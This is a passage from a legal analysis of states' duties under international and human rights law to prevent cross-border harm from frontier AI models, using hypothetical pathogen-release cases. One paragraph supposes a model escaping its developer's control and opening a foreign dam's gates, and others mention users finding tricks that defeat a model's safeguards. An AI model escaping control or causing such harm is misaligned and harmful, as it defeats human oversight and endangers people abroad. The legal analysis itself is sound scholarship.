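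International law treats a federation as one state. California's frontier law therefore counts as part of what the United States has done to prevent harm, although California has no foreign policy. The federal government also cannot excuse a failure to prevent harm in Kenya, for example, on the ground that Congress was unable to pass a bill.

### How much harm, and how likely

The Commission defines *significant* as more than "detectable" but not necessarily "serious" or "substantial". The definition sets no minimum number of casualties, so 30 deaths in Nairobi could be significant harm even though they would fall below the US state threshold. Some incidents would be too minor to qualify, and the breach of Australia's Medicare portal may have been one of them.

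The articles cover a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm, but not a very low probability of harm that is merely significant. A one percent chance that a model will help someone start a pandemic clearly qualifies, but the same chance that it will help someone poison a single family probably does not.

The harm must also be foreseeable, but a state can't escape the duty by not looking, because the test is what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known. Governments must try to identify dangerous activities, and must keep doing so after an activity has begun. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake. A model can similarly become dangerous if users discover a trick that defeats its safeguards.

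States do not bear the risk of consequences that nobody could have foreseen. The American and British governments would have trouble arguing that they could not foresee models helping with biological weapons, since they have been testing models for this. A government that leaves a danger out of its testing mandate may know less about it, but this would help its defense only if a properly informed observer would also have missed the danger.

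### The requirement of physical consequences

The 2001 articles apply only to activities that risk harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission wanted to exclude harm from monetary and other economic policies. It added in its commentary that the activity itself must have a physical quality and that the harm must result from that quality.

Its example is a stockpile of weapons. The articles cover the risk that the stockpile will explode by accident, because that risk comes from the explosives, but not the risk that someone will use the weapons in a war.

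This is a serious obstacle to applying the articles to frontier models. Training computers could catch fire, but frontier laws are about what a model tells people and does over networks. In Case A, the model supplies information, and a group of people makes and releases the pathogen. On a strict reading, the harm doesn't result from any physical quality of the developer's activity.

A case in which a model escaped its developer's control and opened the gates of a foreign dam would be harder to classify. It would resemble the accidental explosion, because nobody would have decided to use the model as a weapon. But the cause would have traveled as data, whereas the Commission was thinking of fumes, floods and radiation. The distance between the two states would not matter, because the articles cover harm to states that do not share a border.

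The customary rule may be wider than the articles, which leave states' other obligations unchanged. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court described a state's duty not to knowingly let its territory be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". That duty does not require physical consequences. France, Germany and the Netherlands have accepted that a duty of due diligence applies to cyberattacks launched from a state's territory. The United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish such a customary rule for cyberspace. If the British view is right, it would also be hard to apply the rule to harm that an AI agent does through a network.

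### Deliberate misuse and the *Alabama*

The host state could also argue that it isn't responsible for what a criminal group does with a product, but an 1872 arbitration suggests that this defense has limits. In 1862, during the American Civil War, a private shipyard near Liverpool built a warship, the *Alabama*, for the Confederacy. Britain was neutral but failed to stop the ship from leaving, and its crew went on to capture or burn more than 60 Union merchant ships. The arbitration tribunal in Geneva ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other ships.

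Britain had argued that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. According to the International Law Commission, the tribunal criticized this standard because it left out a neutral state's obligation to change its laws when they are insufficient.

A host state would point out that the *Alabama* was a warship with one obvious purpose, while a frontier model mostly writes emails and computer code. American diplomats had also warned Britain about that ship, and the two governments had agreed by treaty on the rules the tribunal should apply. The United States would rarely have a warning about a particular group of poisoners, but it might well have test results showing that a model would help them. It could then require the developer to fix the model without knowing who the poisoners were.

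*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. Under it, states should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious threats. The paper argues that this principle, combined with the right to life, obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, an argument that relies on neither the physical-consequences condition nor the *Alabama*. It extends the duty to threats that arise in one state and kill people in another, citing the Inter-American Court of Human Rights on environmental damage.

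The precautionary step is the weaker part of this argument, because the International Court of Justice has never held that the precautionary principle binds all states. But the International Law Commission includes precaution in its account of due diligence, so a government could not justify doing nothing about a pandemic risk just because experts disagreed about its size.

### What due diligence requires

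Due diligence is a standard of conduct, so a state can meet it and still fail to prevent a disaster. When a private company runs the activity, the state has to set up a suitable regulatory system and apply it. The Commission describes the standard as the care expected of "a good Government". It expects more from rich states with developed institutions, and more when the danger is greater. A country rich enough to host a frontier developer will therefore have difficulty arguing that it lacks the money for inspectors.

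States have sometimes accepted blame for regulating badly. In 1986, a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel sent toxic chemicals into the Rhine. The Swiss government acknowledged that it had not used due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry.

The next table sets the main steps in the 2001 articles beside the closest existing frontier rules.

| Step in the 2001 articles | What it could mean for a frontier model | Closest existing rules |
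|---|---|---|
| The state authorizes the activity in advance (Article 6) | a license before training or release | no equivalent in the three US state laws or the EU AI Act |
| Someone assesses possible harm abroad (Article 7) | tests, with an official evaluation of the results | developers' frameworks in the US states, audits in Illinois from 2028, provider assessments in the EU |
| The state notifies states at risk and waits up to six months for a reply (Article 8) | notice before release | none |
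| States exchange information while the activity continues (Article 12) | sharing test results and incident reports | voluntary cooperation between AI institutes |
| The state gives notice of an emergency without delay (Article 17) | an immediate warning to the country in danger | the 24-hour duty on developers, which a call to an American authority may satisfy |

The full list goes beyond what states have accepted as binding. The six-month wait would be especially awkward for AI, since a company may have replaced a model by the time the replies arrived. The duties to assess a risk and, if the assessment confirms it, to notify and consult have firmer support in the Court's decisions. Those decisions concerned the environment and mostly involved neighboring countries, so a host state could still dispute that they apply to AI.

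The International Law Commission accepts that operators, rather than the state, normally carry out the risk assessment, but it presumes that the state will designate an authority to evaluate their work and will take responsibility for the conclusions. California collects summaries of developers' risk assessments, but its frontier law does not require an official to decide whether the assessments are right.

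### Notice when anyone could be a victim

The Commission mainly had in mind activities that threaten a few states, such as a factory upstream from a border, but a model that can help make a contagious pathogen threatens every state.

The articles deal with some of this. If a host state cannot identify all the states at risk before it authorizes an activity, it must notify the others once it learns who they are. When information matters to many states, they can exchange it through an international organization. A host government might therefore send a warning about a model to the World Health Organization, or to every member of the institutes' network, without choosing which countries to warn.

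Governments would not want to send the details of a successful test to almost 200 other states. Article 14 lets a state withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its national security, but the state must still provide as much as it can in good faith. The United States could keep secret the questions that got around a model's safeguards and still tell Kenya that a product on sale in Nairobi would help a novice make a nerve agent.

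The duty to notify is clearest for dangers that domestic laws are most likely to miss. In the example of water-treatment equipment that only one country uses, it is obvious which country to warn, and that country can use the warning to repair the equipment.

A state that has received no notice can ask for one under Article 11 if it has reasonable grounds to believe it is at risk and documents them. For example, Kenya could test a model that is already on sale and send its results to Washington. If the United States still thought notice unnecessary, it would have to explain why. If Kenya wasn't satisfied, the two governments would have to consult. Kenya could ask for a temporary suspension during the talks, but it would have no veto.

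### Whether a territorial limit breaches the rule

The no-harm rule applies to everything a state does about a risk, not only to the wording of its statutes. If Congress amended the FRONTIER Act to count only deaths in the United States, the amendment would not necessarily put the country in breach, because developers would still have to test whether their models help with pathogens.

In the water-treatment example, the host state would probably breach the no-harm rule if no other law or agency covered the danger. The developer could lawfully leave the danger out of its framework, and the government would have neither identified the risk nor made anyone assess it. The state could not use its own statute as an excuse.

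The *Trail Smelter* tribunal cited a Swiss case about how much care people across a border can expect. The canton of Solothurn complained that a shooting range in the neighboring canton of Aargau endangered its territory. Switzerland's Federal Court stopped the shooting, then allowed it to resume once Aargau had made planned improvements. Some danger remained because the land was flat, but the court held that nobody could demand more precautions at a range near a cantonal border than at one in the interior.

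On this approach, foreigners are entitled to the same care as people at home. A harm clause that counted 51 deaths in Ohio but ignored 51 in Ontario would fail that test. But equal care alone is not enough, because a state that neglected its own people could neglect foreigners too. The *Alabama* ruling is the better minimum standard because it requires a state with weak domestic rules to strengthen them.

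Article 15 bars discrimination by nationality, residence or place of injury only in access to courts and other procedures, so it does not apply to the definition of catastrophic risk. It could matter after a disaster. American judges may dismiss a suit if another country's courts are more suitable, and since *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981) they have given less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court than to an American's. That practice may conflict with the article.

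Laws with no territorial limit, such as California's, come closer to meeting the rule because they require developers to consider victims everywhere. But such wording does not satisfy the rule unless officials also apply it. The FRONTIER Act would leave the Secretary of Commerce free to ignore a threat to Kenya, but the no-harm rule would still oblige the United States to use its emergency power or take some other reasonable measure.

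Excluding lawful federal activity leaves another gap, because the no-harm rule covers what a government does itself as well as what companies do. If Congress displaced the state frontier laws without replacing them, the United States would have less evidence of due diligence.

### Vagueness and enforcement

Sceptics can first question the status of the 2001 articles, because the UN General Assembly only "took note" of them, as their special rapporteur recalls (Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). The International Law Commission's web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* lists no treaty based on them.

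The standard is also flexible enough for a host state to interpret in its own favor. When governments consult about a risk, they weigh the activity's benefits to the host against the possible harm to others, and neither has a fixed weight. A government that expects trillions of dollars from AI could always claim that the balance favored its developers. Due diligence for a smelter became more precise as engineers learned to measure and control fumes, but nobody yet knows how much testing makes a frontier model safe.

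Proof is also difficult. In the *Pulp Mills* case, the Court found "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had failed to use due diligence (quoted in Cariboni 2010, *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*). Argentina could at least take samples from its own side of the river, whereas Kenya would need documents from a company in San Francisco and perhaps classified results from the National Security Agency.

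Even a strong case might never reach a court. The United States announced in 1985 that it was ending its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction, and China does not accept it either, so the Court can hear a case against either country only with its consent, for example under a treaty. The articles' fallback is a fact-finding commission, whose report the parties need only consider in good faith. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues more generally that competition over AI conflicts with the collective action that cross-border risks require.

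Vagueness is the weakest of these objections. Courts apply similarly open standards in every negligence case, and industry practice makes them more specific over time. The Commission already refers to accepted international standards, which could include the G7's 2023 code of conduct. If one developer tests whether its models can help with pathogens before releasing them, a government will find it harder to explain why it let a competitor skip the tests.

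A breach of the procedural duties is also much easier to prove than a failure of due diligence, because it is a yes-or-no question whether a government required an assessment before release or sent a warning. Uruguay lost on cooperation, but its win on pollution mattered more in practice because the mill kept operating.

The enforcement objection is mostly right about the two countries that host nearly all frontier developers. The General Assembly can partly get around their refusal by requesting an advisory opinion, as it did on climate change, because this does not require the consent of any particular state. The opinion would not bind the United States or China, but it could influence national courts and strengthen smaller countries' position in negotiations, such as those over an AI treaty.

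### Case A and the host state

Suppose the 200 victims of Case A are in Kenya and the developer is in San Francisco. Their deaths are significant harm, and the developer trained and sold the model under American jurisdiction. But the deaths alone do not put the United States in breach.

Kenya would first have to persuade a court or an arbitrator that the rule covers deliberate misuse of information, despite the Commission's stockpile example. It would then have to show that American officials knew or should have known that the model could give this kind of help, and that they failed to take a reasonable measure against it. To get compensation, it would also have to connect that failure to the deaths. If the group made the pathogen in a third country, that country might share responsibility, because parties to the Biological Weapons Convention must prevent anyone from making such weapons on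 their territory.

The result would depend heavily on what the government knew. If a federal test had shown weeks earlier that the model would guide a novice through the work, and officials had neither pressed the company to fix it nor warned anyone, Kenya would have a reasonable claim. If the tests had found nothing and the group had used a new trick that the company blocked within a day of discovering it, the United States would probably have met its duty.

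In the second version, international law would leave the loss with the victims unless another rule shifted it. The Commission returned to this problem in its *Draft principles on the allocation of loss*, completed in 2006. Because accidents can cause serious loss abroad even when a state has fully complied with its duty of prevention, the Commission recommended that states ensure prompt and adequate compensation, normally by making the operator liable. No such scheme exists for frontier models, and Tran considers compensation for cross-border AI harm much less developed than prevention.

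Once the attack had started, Article 17 would also require the United States to tell Kenya without delay if American officials learned from the developer that the group was still using the model or had planned a second release. Failing to do so would probably be the easiest breach for Kenya to prove. It would also be the closest to *Corfu Channel*, where Albania's responsibility did not depend on who had laid the mines.

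## Whether human rights law protects people in other countries

If the 200 victims of Case A lived in Kenya, the no-harm rule would give the Kenyan government a claim, which it might never bring. Human rights treaties give rights to individuals, so the victims' families could in principle bring a claim themselves. But under most of these treaties a state owes duties only to people within its *jurisdiction*, and lawyers disagree about whether that includes someone in Nairobi whom a company in San Francisco or London has put in danger.

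### What counts as jurisdiction

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on rights such as the right to life, covers people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States, which ratified it in 1992, argues that the "and" means a person must meet both conditions. In its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank, the International Court of Justice found that the Covenant also applies to what a state does abroad when it exercises jurisdiction there.

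The European Convention on Human Rights defines whom it protects by jurisdiction alone. Its drafters first referred to people "residing within" a state's territory, but changed the phrase because they thought residence was too restrictive. The European Court of Human Rights, which interprets the Convention, still treats jurisdiction as mainly territorial. One of the two main exceptions it recognizes is control over a foreign area. The Court's factsheet *Extra-territorial jurisdiction* gives the example of Turkey's military presence in northern Cyprus.

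The other exception applies when a state's agents control a person abroad, as when soldiers hold a prisoner. It can also cover a targeted killing. In *Carter v. Russia* (2021), the Court held Russia responsible for the death of Alexander Litvinenko, whom two men had poisoned with polonium in London. Case A also involves a poisoning abroad, but the poisoners are a private group, and the developer's home state doesn't control Kenya or the people who die there.

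### Control over the source of the harm

Three human rights bodies have accepted a wider test. In 2016, Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights about large infrastructure projects that could damage the environment across the Caribbean. The court replied in 2017 with Advisory Opinion OC-23/17, which held that people abroad can be under the jurisdiction of the state where the harm starts, but only if there is a causal link between an activity in that state and the violation of their rights.

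The Inter-American Court of Human Rights reasoned that the state controls the activity and can prevent the damage. *Inter-American Court of Human Rights’ Advisory Opinion on the Environment*, a briefing from the American Society of International Law, describes this as redefining the usual test, which is whether the state controls a person or a place. The court was more cautious in its own summary, where it called jurisdiction outside a state's territory exceptional.

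The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, took a similar position a year later. Its guidance on the right to life, *General comment No. 36 (2018) on Article 6 of the ICCPR* (2018), includes people outside any territory the state controls if the state's "military or other activities" affect their right to life "in a direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". Another paragraph extends the duty to the activities of companies based in the state. According to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018), the test is control over a person's enjoyment of the right, whereas earlier tests required control over the person.

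A meeting record of the UN Human Rights Committee contains a draft that required a "[direct,] significant and foreseeable" impact, with "direct" still undecided. The Committee kept "direct" and dropped "significant", so the final text sets no minimum size of harm but requires a closer connection to the harm. The same test appears in a ruling on the right to life under the African Charter, available in the case-law database of IHRDA, an African human rights institute. That ruling also mentions companies based in the state.

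The third body is the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child. Sixteen children, including Greta Thunberg, complained to it that Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey had done too little about climate change. The Committee adopted the Inter-American test in its decision on Argentina, known as *Sacchi* (*Decision adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol*, 2021). According to Climate Case Chart's *Sacchi et al. v. Argentina et al*, the Committee held that children abroad are within a state's jurisdiction if the state controls the source of the emissions and its acts or omissions have a causal link to the harm. The harm also had to be reasonably foreseeable, and the Committee found that it was. The children still lost, because they had not first used the courts of the countries they accused.

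### Why the European Court refused

Six young people from Portugal made a similar argument after the wildfires of 2017, in a complaint against Portugal and 32 other countries. The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously against them in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024). It rejected the complaint against Portugal because the applicants had not tried the Portuguese courts first, and the complaints against the other countries because the applicants lived outside their jurisdiction.

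The applicants conceded that they did not fit either established exception. They argued that the other countries controlled their "Convention interests", meaning their life, health and homes, because those countries knew about climate change and could reduce emissions. The Court accepted several of the facts behind this argument. It agreed that states have ultimate control over public and private emissions on their territory, that there is a certain causal relationship between those emissions and harm abroad, and that the problem is "of a truly existential nature for humankind". It nevertheless refused to create a new ground of jurisdiction, mainly for these reasons:

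- Jurisdiction is a threshold question, so the gravity of a harm cannot bring a person within it.
- A state must control the person, and control over the person's interests is too loose a test. Almost anyone in the world could then bring a claim against any member state, and states could not foresee how far their duties reached.
- Emissions come from basic activities such as housing and transport, and they cause harm through a long and diffuse chain of effects.
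- Each state already has to answer to its own residents for its share of the problem, so there is no gap in protection.

The applicants had also relied on OC-23/17, *Sacchi* and the International Law Commission's articles on transboundary harm. The Court replied that OC-23/17 and *Sacchi* rested on a notion of jurisdiction that its own case law didn't recognize. It treated the articles as rules between states. The articles distinguish an activity in one state's jurisdiction from its effects in another's.

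The result is hard to defend in principle. A commentary on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog calls it "odd" that international law can attribute harmful conduct to a state that has no jurisdiction over the victims. Arslan (2022) had already argued in *The Extraterritorial Application of Human Rights Treaties* that control over an area or a person is the wrong test for environmental harm that crosses a border. The Court's worry about unlimited claims is still serious, because a test based on causes and effects would turn many ordinary decisions about trade, energy or medicine into human rights questions for people everywhere.

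The table shows how the four bodies differ and which of four countries with advanced AI developers have ratified the treaty each body interprets.

| Body | What the state has to control | United States | China | United Kingdom | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Human Rights Committee | the victim's enjoyment of the right to life | yes | signed only | yes | yes |
| Inter-American Court | the activity that causes the harm | signed only | no | no | no |
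| Committee on the Rights of the Child | the source of the harm | signed only | yes | yes | yes |
| European Court | the place or the person | no | no | yes | yes |

Judgments of the European Court and the Inter-American Court bind the states that are parties to the case. Advisory opinions such as OC-23/17 and the findings of the UN committees carry weight, but states sometimes disagree with them. The United States, for example, objected to the passage on extraterritorial reach in the draft of General Comment 36.

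### Case A under the European test

If the developer is in London, the 200 Kenyan victims are outside British jurisdiction under *Duarte Agostinho*, and the United Kingdom owed them no duty under the European Convention on Human Rights to regulate the company.

A lawyer for the families would try to distinguish the climate case. The Court expressly left aside "more localised transboundary environmental harm", such as pollution from one factory near a border. It also contrasted emissions with specific dangerous activities and installations. Training a frontier model is a specific activity, only a few companies do it, and in Case A a single model contributed to a single release. The causal chain from developer to victim is much shorter than the one from car exhaust in Oslo to a wildfire in Portugal.

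But British officials still had no control over the victims, and a model that can help make a pathogen could hurt almost anyone, which is the kind of unlimited reach the judges rejected. The argument would be stronger for a model that could disable equipment used in only one foreign country, because the possible victims would be limited. The Court's claim that there is no gap in protection also fails in that example. British residents can demand that their government control a pandemic risk, which also benefits people abroad. But if the danger is confined to Kenya, nobody in Britain is a victim who could make that demand, and the Kenyan government has no power over the company in London.

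If police in London investigated the developer, the victims' families might gain a right to have the investigation done properly. Under the Court's case law, a state that opens its own criminal investigation into a death abroad can create a jurisdictional link with the victim's relatives. The duty to investigate properly arises only after the deaths.

In Case B, 5 people die in the United Kingdom and 55 die elsewhere. The 5 are within the United Kingdom's jurisdiction, so the state owes them real protection. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the Court found that Turkey had violated the right to life after methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities two years earlier. By analogy, a British government that knew a model could guide novices through making a pathogen would have to regulate the developer. The 55 people elsewhere would also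 benefit from this regulation, but they would have no right to demand it.

### Case A under the wider test

If the developer is in San Francisco, the United States has control over the source of the harm in the Inter-American sense, because it can regulate the company that trained the model and sold access to it. If the group made the pathogen in a laboratory in Kenya, the United States has no control over that laboratory. This need not defeat the claim, since the Committee held in *Sacchi* that a state could be responsible for its share of a harm to which many countries had contributed. If the group had used stolen weights, the United States would still have had control over how the company stored them.

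Foreseeability depends mostly on what test results the government had or should have obtained. Directness is harder to establish, because General Comment 36 requires a direct impact on the victims, and here a criminal group made its own decision to kill after the company had sold its product. A decision the UN Human Rights Committee published in 2021 suggests how it might treat this. The Committee held that Italy had jurisdiction over migrants who drowned outside Italian waters in 2013. They had telephoned the Italian coast guard for help, and an Italian navy ship was nearby. Kenyan victims of a poisoning would have had no such contact with American officials.

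In the other case, Palestinian villagers complained that Canada had failed to control two Canadian-registered companies that were building homes in an Israeli settlement on the villagers' land. In 2017 the Committee accepted that a state may have to control what its companies do abroad, but it rejected the complaint because the villagers had not shown a close enough connection between Canada's duties, the companies' actions and the harm. A family in Nairobi would probably face the same objection unless it could show that American officials knew about the specific danger. The Inter-American test should be easier to satisfy because it requires a causal link but does not use the word "direct".

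If the wider test applied, the state would have to do more than pass a law. The Inter-American Court says it must regulate and supervise the activity, require an assessment of its impact, prepare for emergencies and limit any damage. According to the summary by InforMEA, a UN-backed portal on environmental treaties, people who might be affected by cross-border damage must also have access to the courts, whatever their nationality or residence and wherever the damage occurs. The families in Case A might need only an ordinary negligence claim.

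If Kenyans were within American jurisdiction under the wider test, the Covenant's ban on discrimination would protect them. A law that counted only deaths in the United States could then breach that ban, although the government would answer that the law distinguishes by place rather than nationality, since it would also exclude an American tourist killed in Nairobi. Japan's wording would be harder to defend because it refers to citizens.

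The families would have few places to take a claim against the United States. It has not agreed to let the UN Human Rights Committee hear individual complaints against it, and it has not ratified the other two treaties that support the wider test. The families could petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which hears complaints against the United States under a 1948 declaration, but the US government treats the Commission's findings as recommendations.

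A developer in Paris would be a more interesting test, because France accepts complaints to both the UN Human Rights Committee and the European Court. The European Court could reject the same families' complaint for lack of jurisdiction even if they had an arguable case before the Committee. They would have to choose carefully between the two, since France does not let the Committee consider a matter that another international body has already considered. They would also have to go through the French courts first, which the applicants in both climate cases failed to do in the countries they accused.

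Hardly any scholars have worked through these questions for frontier models. The right-to-life argument in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* relies on the Inter-American approach, and a European state could cite *Duarte Agostinho* against it. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, writes more generally that human rights standards on AI are not yet very precise. Most of the detailed work on cross-border harm concerns pollution, which doesn't raise the question of whether a murderer's choice breaks the chain of causation.

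### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe, the 46-country organization behind the European Convention, also produced the first binding treaty on AI. It opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Parties must make sure that activities in the life cycle of AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The treaty's article on scope refers to activities and doesn't specify where the affected people must be. But the treaty mainly requires parties to respect the human rights duties they already have, so whether the United Kingdom had to consider Kenyan victims would still depend on the dispute over jurisdiction. The treaty does encourage parties to include other countries when they exchange information about AI's effects on human rights, so Kenya could receive a warning without joining the treaty.

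The treaty covers private companies less firmly than public authorities. Each party must "address" the risks companies create, either by applying the treaty's principles to companies or by taking other measures. According to Stoyanova, the negotiators lowered the level of protection during drafting, partly by allowing this choice. Norway declared that it would apply the principles to private actors, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The EU declared that it would do so through the AI Act, for companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the Union. A model that a Paris company sold only in Africa would fall outside that declaration.

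The treaty's exemptions are wide:

- A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests.
- Matters of national defense are outside it altogether.
- Research on systems not yet available for use is also outside it, unless testing could interfere with people's rights.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security provision a "blanket exemption" and notes that it applies whatever type of entity does the work. A private developer that builds a hacking tool for an intelligence agency could therefore benefit from it. Exempt work must still comply with international law, including human rights obligations. Whether those human rights obligations protect people in the country that the agency attacks again depends on whose jurisdiction they are in.

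None of this was in force in late 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members. The Dutch database listed 21 signatories in October, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified, on May 15, 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so four more ratifications are needed, at least three from members. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business newspaper, suggests that governments may be slow because ratification can require parliamentary votes and new domestic rules. They may also be wary of the conference of parties, which would interpret the treaty and monitor how states apply it. Until the treaty is in force, signatories only have to avoid acts that would defeat its purpose.

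### Whether the EU Charter follows the Commission abroad

The European Commission enforces the AI Act against the largest developers, and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds it when it does. Article 2 of the Charter gives "everyone" the right to life. Article 51 lists the institutions that the Charter binds. Unlike Article 1 of the European Convention on Human Rights, it does not limit protection to people within a jurisdiction.

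Someone in Kenya could therefore argue that the Commission must consider Kenyan lives when it decides whether to restrict a model. The Commission could reply that Charter rights have the same meaning and scope as the matching rights in the European Convention, so *Duarte Agostinho* limits them too. That reply is doubtful because the Charter provision that equates these rights also lets EU law give more protection, and *Duarte Agostinho* was about the Convention's jurisdiction clause, which the Charter lacks.

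EU judges have taken some steps toward applying the Charter abroad. In 2015, the EU's General Court annulled part of a trade agreement with Morocco because the Council had not examined whether it might harm the rights of people in Western Sahara. The Court of Justice reversed the judgment a year later because the agreement did not apply to that territory, so it did not decide whether the Council had to examine those effects. In 2024, the Court of Justice allowed relatives of people killed or missing in Kosovo to proceed with part of a case about an EU mission's investigations there. That mission operated in Kosovo, whereas a Commission official who leaves a risk to Kenya out of an assessment does so in Brussels.

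The Charter probably applies to the Commission's decision but demands little of it, because a duty to protect people abroad from a private company is harder to establish than a duty not to harm them. The Charter could still affect how courts read the AI Act, since they prefer interpretations that respect fundamental rights. If the phrase "at Union level" can refer either to the scale of a risk or to its location, a judge who thought the Charter protected Kenyans would have a reason to read it as scale.

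The families would also have trouble getting a court to hear their case. Individuals can challenge EU legislation or a decision addressed to someone else only under narrow conditions, which usually include showing that it affects them differently from everyone else. In 2018, a family from northern Kenya joined families from Fiji and several European countries in a lawsuit arguing that the EU's emissions targets were too weak and violated their rights under the Charter. The Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2021 because the targets did not concern the applicants individually, and it never decided whether the Charter protected the family in Kenya.
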